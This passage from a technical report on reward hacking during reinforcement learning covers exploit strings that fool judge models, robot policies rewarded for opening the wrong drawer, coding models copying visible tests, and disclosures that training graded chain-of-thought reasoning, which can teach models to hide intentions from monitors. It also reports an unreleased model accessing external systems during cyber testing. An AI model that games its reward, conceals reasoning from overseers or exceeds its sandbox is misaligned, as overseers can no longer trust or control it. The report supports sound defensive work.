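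Lyu and colleagues combine the two quantities. Propensity is how often the starting policy produces a given kind of output, and multiplying it by the verifier's false-positive rate for that kind gives the exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

The expected number of rewarded exploits in an early training step is exposure times the number of answers per step. With 32 prompts and 8 answers to each, a step has 256 answers. If 2% of them contain one exploit and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the policy is rewarded for it about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 times per step. An exploit that appears in only 0.5% of answers but is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first exploit is therefore the worse flaw by exposure, although testing the judge alone would rank the second one as worse.

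### Testing the forecast on judge models

To test this, Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, with a judge model as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns, including lone symbols, random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. For each pattern, they chose one string and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it across 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% as many as one training run generates.

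Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers matched any of these patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given out about 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore trained the policy to write the exploit strings more often, by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers with some replaced by those strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so a pattern that was common in one version was rare in another. Each judge's false-positive rates stayed the same.

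A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two, but in five runs it had neither.

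The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs. Six more runs each started from a different policy. In these, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were right. The table shows three of these runs.

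| Planted patterns | Propensity | Judge accepts | Rewards expected per step | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" found the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
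| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure can also be used to predict roughly when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, it began after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. For the first pattern in the table, this relationship predicted that exploitation would begin at step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. All six predictions of this kind held, but exploitation always began earlier than the central estimate.

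Huang and colleagues trained one of the seven judges. It was more accurate than the model they started from but easier to fool. The policy exploited the trained judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one of three.

### Easy problems, blocked patterns and later takeovers

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns that received as many as 9.4 rewards per step never spread.

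GRPO's normalization probably explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted more than 60%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. An exploit that the judge sometimes rejects also has negative advantages to make up for. On average, it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score, in which q₀ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts:

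score = propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √( q₀(1 − q₀) )

An exploit with a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 70% scores 0.025 on hard problems, where q₀ is about 0.2, but only 0.0025 on easy problems, where q₀ is about 0.64. This score picked out the same first exploits as plain exposure and was slightly better at identifying the patterns that never spread. It needs only one extra measurement, so there is little reason to leave it out.

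In four other runs, a rule rejected one pattern to simulate a repair. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of them. In the fourth, it predicted a pattern that never spread, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above the 26% for an average answer. The second score was also wrong in that run. In two of the four runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the policy exploited another pattern instead. A team that fixes the flaw at the top of its list should recalculate the scores and expect to fix several more.

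Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In the table's second run, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by the end of training. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so only a pattern that the judge accepted more often, such as "Thought process:" at 86%, could still gain. In the first run, the judge accepted the claim about theorems more often than the winning pattern, but the policy had stopped writing it, so it never took over. The false-positive rate is therefore a better guide to later exploits than to the first one, if the policy still produces them.

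The largest limitation is that the experiments relied on planted strings. In three control runs without them, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show that propensity matters, but not how often a policy of this kind would find such flaws by itself. They also cover only one small model, one kind of mathematics problem and 14 patterns that earlier studies had already described, and a larger model may find a pattern that isn't among the 14.

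A pattern can also be too rare to measure. If it doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which means at most 0.19 rewards per step even if the judge always accepts it. Patterns below 1.92 rewards per step didn't spread in the main runs, but a longer run gives a rare pattern more chances to be rewarded, so 1.92 isn't a safe limit for other projects.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

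Some flaws reward an outcome that is already common and looks a lot like success. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied this problem with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight camera frames to estimate the probability that the robot has completed the instructed task. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong drawer in another 14.1%.

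Training with Robometer as the reward raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 percentage points, even though two common checks suggested that the reward was sound. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, and training raised the success rate by 10.2 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

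The problem carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 trials per policy, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

The 85% figure is misleading because most failures are easy to recognize. In most of them the robot makes little progress, and successes outscore these about 91% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, successes win only 54% of comparisons, which is hardly better than chance. Since wrong-drawer failures are just 17% of all failures, the average still looks good:

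0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

### When an outcome becomes more common

The formula for the optimal policy multiplies starting probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, which also gives how often each outcome will occur after training. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.5, other failures score 0.1, and β is 0.2.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | Final share |
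|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.5 | 12.18 | 2.07 | 42% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.5 | 12.18 | 1.71 | 35% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.14 | 23% |

Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both become about 2.5 times as common, while the other failures become rarer. A team that tracks only the success rate would see it more than double and miss the rise in wrong-drawer failures. If opening the wrong drawer had scored 0.1, like the other failures, success would have reached 60% and wrong-drawer failures would have fallen to 7%.

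The general rule comes from looking at gentle training, where β is large. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

new share ≈ old share × ( 1 + (outcome's mean reward − overall mean reward) / β )

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, which is 0.224 in the example. Wrong-drawer failures only have to outscore the average attempt, not the successes, and that is easy when most attempts fail badly.

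The stronger the training (the lower β is), the higher an outcome has to score to become more common. At β = 0.2, it has to score more than about 0.32. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring attempts remain. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler version of the drawer task, where some wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores of all. In two runs, wrong-drawer failures took over and success fell. The usual checks do catch this kind of damage.

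A failure's score should be compared with the average score of the outcomes it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the mean score of all attempts. In a second task, the robot has to put a red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy picks a cube by its position, and swapping the cubes largely swaps which one it stacks. Stacking the decoy therefore competes directly with stacking the target, and should become more common only if it scores higher.

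Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when a near-red decoy was in that position, and decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

### The check and its record

The rule uses only attempts by the starting policy, so developers can apply it before training:

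1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make those failures more common.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. In the table, the comparison score is the mean of all attempts for drawers and the mean of target stacks for cubes.

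| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B (another reward model) | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, different starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
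| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Cubes, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Cubes, target in second position | Below 0.73 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, near-red and blue decoys mixed | Below 0.67 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Cubes, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training. (The rise from 14% to 16% matches what training on true task completion produced.) The evidence is narrow, though, because it covers only two tasks and eight of the nine rewards are versions of Robometer. The size of a score gap is also a poor predictor of the size of the effect. For example, the second drawer policy had a larger gap than the first but a smaller rise.

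The check took between 120 and 512 attempts. A single training run took 5,040, and the researchers repeated most runs at least three times. In simulation, software can label the attempts using the position of every object. On a real robot, a person would have to watch a few hundred videos, which is tedious but feasible.

### Repairing the drawer reward

Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. The researchers also tried subtracting the score that an attempt would have received if the instruction had named the other drawer, but this made things worse because wrong-drawer failures then scored above successes. Setting the reward to zero whenever another drawer moved didn't work either, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

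The successful repair changes the frames Robometer receives. After each attempt, the software copies the simulated scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the frames again. A drawer the robot opened by mistake then appears in its starting position, so the attempt earns little reward, while the correct drawer still appears open.

With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the true completion signal, and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. In the cube placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. As a control, the researchers rendered the scene again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator for training and works only when the instruction makes clear which objects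 should move.

### What each method requires

To calculate exposure, a team needs a program that recognizes each pattern, a few thousand samples from the starting policy, and the verifier's false-positive rate for each pattern. The team then knows which exploit to expect first and roughly when. Luo and colleagues' method needs a label for every complete attempt and some understanding of which outcomes compete. It predicts whether a failure will become more common, but not how soon.

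For tricks that are rare at first, exposure is a better guide than the formula for the optimal policy, which ignores how long training takes to find them. Suppose a trick appears once in 100,000 answers and always earns full reward. It may dominate the optimal policy's answers, but a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each would produce it less than once on average. Comparing mean rewards works better for failures that the policy already produces often, because training doesn't have to discover them first.

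Both methods can only rank flaws that the earlier checks have found. Nobody can measure the propensity for an exploit they haven't identified, and an attempt that both the reward and the person labeling it wrongly accept counts as a success.

A team that can't sample its starting policy can still rank flaws by false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues measured how well false-positive rate and exposure each separate exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. False-positive rate alone scored 0.94, and exposure scored 0.97. Exposure has a clearer advantage when a team must decide which flaw to fix first.

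### Flaws that do little harm

A reward can contain a flaw that training never exploits. In experiments with biased judges, Wang and colleagues planted four biases in each of two task sets, instruction following and medical questions. Each bias added reward for a feature such as certain words, self-praise, a blessing or a fixed format. The policy exploited six of the eight biases, but never the one for blessings on the instruction tasks or the one for a fixed format on the medical questions. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings, but they didn't test this.

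The six exploits began between step 68 and step 478. They started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, probably because ordinary training then made the feature more common. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones, and it took more than 450 steps to spread in both settings. Measuring propensity at the start would miss such changes.

The best evidence that a widespread flaw can do little harm comes from an experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Rajan cites the experiment and makes no separate claim about how leaky tests affect training. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the researcher fixed the main analysis in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks under two rewards. One reward used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used an extended set of about 105 per task. Each reward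 had five runs of 400 steps.

Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the extended tests. This share predicted well where the original tests would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the share was above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

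Yet on new problems, the model trained on the extended tests was only 0.20 percentage points better, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests didn't grow during training. Two other small models also showed no growth over 800 steps, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

Part of the explanation is that GRPO gives the same advantage to every passing program in a group. If a group contains both correct and incorrect programs that pass, the update doesn't favor the incorrect ones. In about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, all of the passing programs failed the extended tests, so wrong code could have spread from there. But the wrong programs had little in common. For the most persistent flaw, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made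 the same kinds of mistakes.

The result may not hold for larger models or longer runs. The damage may also vary between models. On new tasks with leaky tests, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but a second model showed the opposite pattern. Some of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were correct, because those tests also have faults. For a team with limited time, the most useful finding may be that 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the errors.

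Random errors can be fairly harmless too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of groups. A 20% chance of reversal makes both error rates 20%, so J is still 0.6 and the average push is in the right direction. At that rate, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, though the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points.

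Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors each time the model saw a problem, so the model had no fixed weakness to exploit. When a small judge model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 when the code ran the tests. That comparison involved one run with that judge, and it doesn't show whether consistent errors or simply more errors caused the lower score.

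This reassurance can fail when the same trick works on many problems. In an experiment for *The Weakest Link* (2026), researchers trained a small coding model on MBPP and another set of programming problems, with the unit tests visible in the prompt. The model learned to copy those tests into its code. On MBPP's test problems, 92.0% of its answers passed, but it scored 1.8% on the paper's stricter measure. Copying from the prompt works across problems, unlike the scattered mistakes in the leaky-test experiment, so rewarding it on one problem makes the policy more likely to do it on others.

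## The trial run and the decision to start training

Reward code can pass every earlier check and still fail when it runs with the rest of the training software. For example, the prompt might ask for long reasoning while the length limit leaves room for only a few sentences. Neither setting is wrong by itself, so tests of single components won't catch the conflict. A trial run can catch it because it runs the complete system for a few dozen steps on easy tasks before the team pays for the full run.

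### Tiny tasks with known results

Developers begin the trial with probe environments, which are tiny tasks whose correct result they know in advance. Each probe isolates one component or adds one requirement, so the first failure narrows down where the fault is. If the trial started with the real task, a flat reward could come from a fault in almost any part of the system.

AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for users of a training library, provides a series for conventional agents. Many of these agents train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward.

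| Probe | What the agent should learn | Likely fault if this probe is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, and the reward is always 1 | The observation is worth 1 | The critic's loss |
| The reward depends on the observation | Which observation is worth more | How the critic learns from its input |
| The reward also needs discounting | The discounted value | The discounting code |
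| One observation, and the reward depends on the action | Which action to take | The policy's loss or update |
| The right action depends on the observation | Which action suits each observation | Batching, settings or the algorithm as a whole |

AgileRL also has four probes for language models. In the simplest, the prompt and the correct digit never change. In the second, the prompt is a single digit, and the correct answer is its remainder after division by 3, plus 1, so 7 should produce 2. The third is a harder version that uses the sum of two digits instead. In the last, the model moves along a line over several turns. Only the opening message names the target, so the model has to use what it read earlier.

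The score at which a run stalls can help identify the fault. If the ten digits are equally likely, a model that never sees the prompt can score at most 40%, by always answering 1, which is correct for 0, 3, 6 and 9. If a run solves the fixed-digit probe but stalls at 40% on the next one, the prompt probably isn't reaching the model. With two digits, the maximum score without the prompt is 34%.

The probes give a reward of +1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in the text and −1 otherwise. Since the correct answer to both remainder probes is always 1, 2 or 3, the text "123" earns full reward every time. AgileRL points out that some of its evaluation scripts require an exact match, so a team could see a perfect reward alongside 0% accuracy even though the training code works.

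Probes have found real bugs. *MDP Playground* (2019) describes a version of Ray, a software library, in which the DQN algorithm did well on a toy task but Rainbow, an extension of DQN, did poorly. By changing Rainbow's settings on toy tasks, the researchers quickly traced the problem to a broken component that adds noise to the network, then confirmed the bug on more complex tasks. In *DERAIL* (2020), Freire, Gleave and colleagues built similar tasks for algorithms that learn rewards from human data, and used them to find design flaws in a popular implementation.

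These probes don't touch the real data or reward code. Verma's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends testing the data with about an hour of supervised training on worked solutions. Malformed examples tend to keep the loss high, whereas in a healthy run it fell smoothly from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. The developer should also have the model write some answers unaided, because the loss can fall even if the model still can't produce a usable answer.

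### When the reward stays flat

Verma's first reinforcement learning run earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps because the base model could never solve the task. A later run used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. The first version of that run also failed, because every answer hit the 256-token limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers hit the limit, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

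Verma suggests asking three questions about a flat reward, in this order, before changing the algorithm:

1. Do the answers finish before the length limit?
2. Does the reward code find an answer in them?
3. Do the rewards vary within each group?

The order matters because truncation can cause the other two symptoms. If every answer is cut off before its box, the extractor finds nothing, every reward is zero, and rewards don't vary within any group. Someone who looked only at the groups might conclude the task was too hard and switch to easier problems, when a longer limit would have been enough.

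A high extraction rate can also be misleading. In another of Verma's projects, a model's reasoning filled the 512-token limit before it reached the boxed answer, and a fallback rule extracted an intermediate number instead. Such a rule finds an answer in nearly every output, so the extraction rate stays high even when the answers are wrong. After Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned off the long reasoning and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model scored 89.5%. With 200 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. Developers should read a few dozen extracted answers next to the full outputs.

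If answers finish and the extractor works, the remaining question is how often the policy succeeds. When each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Share of answers correct | Groups with varied rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

With 32 prompts per step and a success rate of 1%, only two or three groups per step contribute to the update. With real problem sets, the number is usually lower than the formula gives because they mix very easy and very hard problems.

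The log should count all-wrong and all-right groups separately because they need opposite responses. For all-wrong groups, the developer runs reference solutions through the live system and tries easier problems only if the solutions earn full reward. All-right groups can mean that the problems are too easy or that the verifier accepts everything, and the developer can run a trivial policy to find out which. A plateau near the top may mean that training has succeeded, as when one of Verma's runs leveled off at 94% to 95% on school word problems.

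Before launch, Verma also sets a rule that the team will stop and change the task if the first steps produce no reward and no varied groups. One step of 256 answers without a success suggests a success rate below about 1.2%, by the formula used for trivial policies. That limit is somewhat too low, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.

### A control with random rewards

Some models improve on benchmarks even when the reward is random, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that the reward works. Gupta and Joshi report the best-known case, a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard test, by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a newer competition test.

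Researchers still dispute the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on the size of each update, which may favor behaviors the model already has. Others suspect memorization, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another possible explanation is that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

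In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, so memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation. They took two checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterward. They had each checkpoint write a set of answers, then trained each checkpoint on each set with the same random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

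| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the effect. The averages also depend heavily on luck. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average.

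Training could raise scores even without real questions. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. One checkpoint started at 20.5% on real problems and reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

A team can run the same kind of control on its own system by repeating the trial with the rewards shuffled within each group. Each group keeps the same number of accepted answers, so the advantages have the same sizes but are assigned to answers at random. The team then compares accuracy on held-out problems between the original and shuffled trials, running each several times because one lucky run could skew the result. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one model family, using benchmarks newer than the models, and adding a control that rewards only the format.

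If the shuffled reward does as well as the real one, the rising score is not evidence that the reward code works. If the real reward does clearly better, that reward carries some information about correctness, but it may still have exploits that a short run didn't reach.

### What the verifier receives

Most of the earlier tests use inputs that a developer prepared. They can't show what the running system sends to the verifier, which may include text the verifier shouldn't receive.

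In 2026 two developers disclosed errors of this kind involving the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model can learn to omit those signs and still misbehave.

The Alignment Forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* summarizes Anthropic's reports of errors that exposed models' reasoning to the reward code. One technical error did so in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. One commenter doubts that the larger error had any effect, because it was confined to computer use, office tasks and some science tasks, where only the result should matter.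 A reply points out that a judge model could easily penalize a stated plan to cheat even when its job is to assess the result.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in how well the reasoning can be monitored, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer writes that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised about deploying those models.

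One of the two checks that the Alignment Forum post proposes is to read 100 random examples of the exact text that the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes contain private reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples contains any is about 0.02%. If only 0.01% of episodes do, the chance that at least one example does is about 1%. The reader also has to know what to look for, and early samples may leave out some of the environments that training will use.

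In the other check, which is automatic, software changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and scores the attempt again. If the reward changes by more than the judge's normal variation, the reasoning is reaching the reward code. Running this check on a few attempts from every environment would catch an error confined to one rare environment, which random sampling would probably miss. The post estimates that a reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it calls its account of what went wrong speculation.

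The same approach can test whether each answer is scored against the key for its own problem. The developer shifts the answer key by one problem and rescores the trial's outputs. The acceptance rate should fall to about the level of guessing. If it rises, the original pairing was wrong.

### How much error training tolerates

In theory, learning speed is proportional to J when errors are purely random, so a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as one without errors. Experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey had worse results. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J. In one coding experiment with a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without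 errors.

How the errors are distributed within groups also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing whole groups of verdicts did little harm, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the model's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a group of eight wrong answers, reversing every verdict leaves all the advantages at zero, while reversing one verdict gives that answer an advantage of +2.65.

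Systematic errors are more dangerous because their rate can grow. If a particular phrase triggers the error, rewarding the phrase makes it more common, which produces more errors. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how often such errors will occur during training. In the survey's arithmetic experiments, accuracy was 64.3% with a verifier that accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier.

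In the same experiments, switching to a perfect verifier every tenth step let stalled runs recover slowly, but preventing a collapse required switching every second step. These results may not hold for every model, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used one from the Qwen family.

### Deciding whether to start

A fault should block the run if it affects most tasks, lets the policy control its own score, or could do damage that later training won't reliably undo. If a fault affects only some tasks, the team can remove those tasks, start training on the rest, and add the removed tasks back after fixing and retesting them. Small errors that the policy can't learn to trigger are usually acceptable.

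| Block the run | Repair and retest | Accept and record |
|---|---|---|
| A term or the update has the wrong sign | The verifier rejects one notation for correct answers | Rare wrong verdicts with no visible pattern |
| The policy can change the tests or the verifier | Some tasks reject their own reference solution | Varied wrong programs that pass and share no trick |
| The reward code receives private reasoning that it should not see | A few tasks account for most false positives | A known exploit that never appears in several thousand starting samples |
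| One exploit works on many tasks and has high exposure | The length limit cuts off some correct answers | Modest random noise, if J stays well above zero |
| No group has varied rewards | Shuffled rewards do as well as real ones | |

This sorting is a judgment based on the evidence for each kind of fault, and no study has tested it as a whole. The severity of a fault can move it to another column. For example, a rejected notation should block the run if the policy uses it for nearly every answer. An accepted exploit needs a counter in the training log, since the policy may eventually find it during a long run.

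The team should write down its limits before the trial, because by the time the results arrive it may have already reserved the hardware and announced a date. Someone also needs the authority to decide that training will not start.

A run may have to wait even when the reward code is sound. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Trial runs for agents therefore need effective isolation from external systems from the first step.

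### Rerunning the checks

A passed check covers only the code, prompts, data and starting model that the team tested. If the team changes any of them, it should rerun every check whose result the change could affect.

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Any code, including a refactor or a library update | Sign tests, reference solutions, malformed answers and probes |
| The policy's prompt or the length limit | Truncation, extraction and exposure |
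| The judge model or its prompt | False positives, false negatives and exposure |
| Tasks or answer keys | Trivial policies, reference solutions and a sample of exploit searches |
| The starting model | Exposure, variation within groups and the random-reward control |

The code tests can run automatically on every change, as *MDP Playground* suggests for toy environments, even on changes that supposedly alter nothing, like the refactor behind the 2019 sign bug. A new starting model needs a new trial even if it seems nearly the same. Mao and colleagues' later checkpoint had seen only 5 billion more tokens than the earlier one, after 3,896 billion, yet the two responded very differently to the same training data. (Those 5 billion tokens came from a more carefully selected mixture.)

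### What to watch during training

The full run should continue the trial's measurements of truncation, extraction, all-wrong and all-right groups, and the raw value of each reward term. Limits on these measurements can pause the run automatically at night, when nobody is there to stop it. People should read samples too. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends watching agents act because learning curves can hide an exploit.

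Error rates also need to be measured again as the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% from stronger ones. To track this, a team can run a slower, stricter verifier on a random sample of the answers the usual one accepts.

The stricter verifier can also correct the reward during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, starting from a policy that already used an exploit in 24% of its answers. They could check only about a third of the accepted answers, so they started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers. Each check in these groups removes more of the reward for exploiting, because an exploit that is the only accepted answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, while one that is among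 12 accepted answers gets only 0.56.

An accepted answer earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Lowering the reward for a caught exploit to 0.5 may only make all the rewards in its group equal, which removes the push toward the exploit but doesn't push the policy away from it. Li and colleagues therefore gave caught exploits −2.5, which is 3 points below an ordinary failure, just as a pass is 3 points above one. Exploits nearly disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers checked groups in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers late in training were still exploits.

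The method assumes the stricter verifier is reliable, since a correct answer it rejects would also earn −2.5. Adding such a penalty changes the reward code, so the team should first run the reference solutions through the stricter verifier as well.
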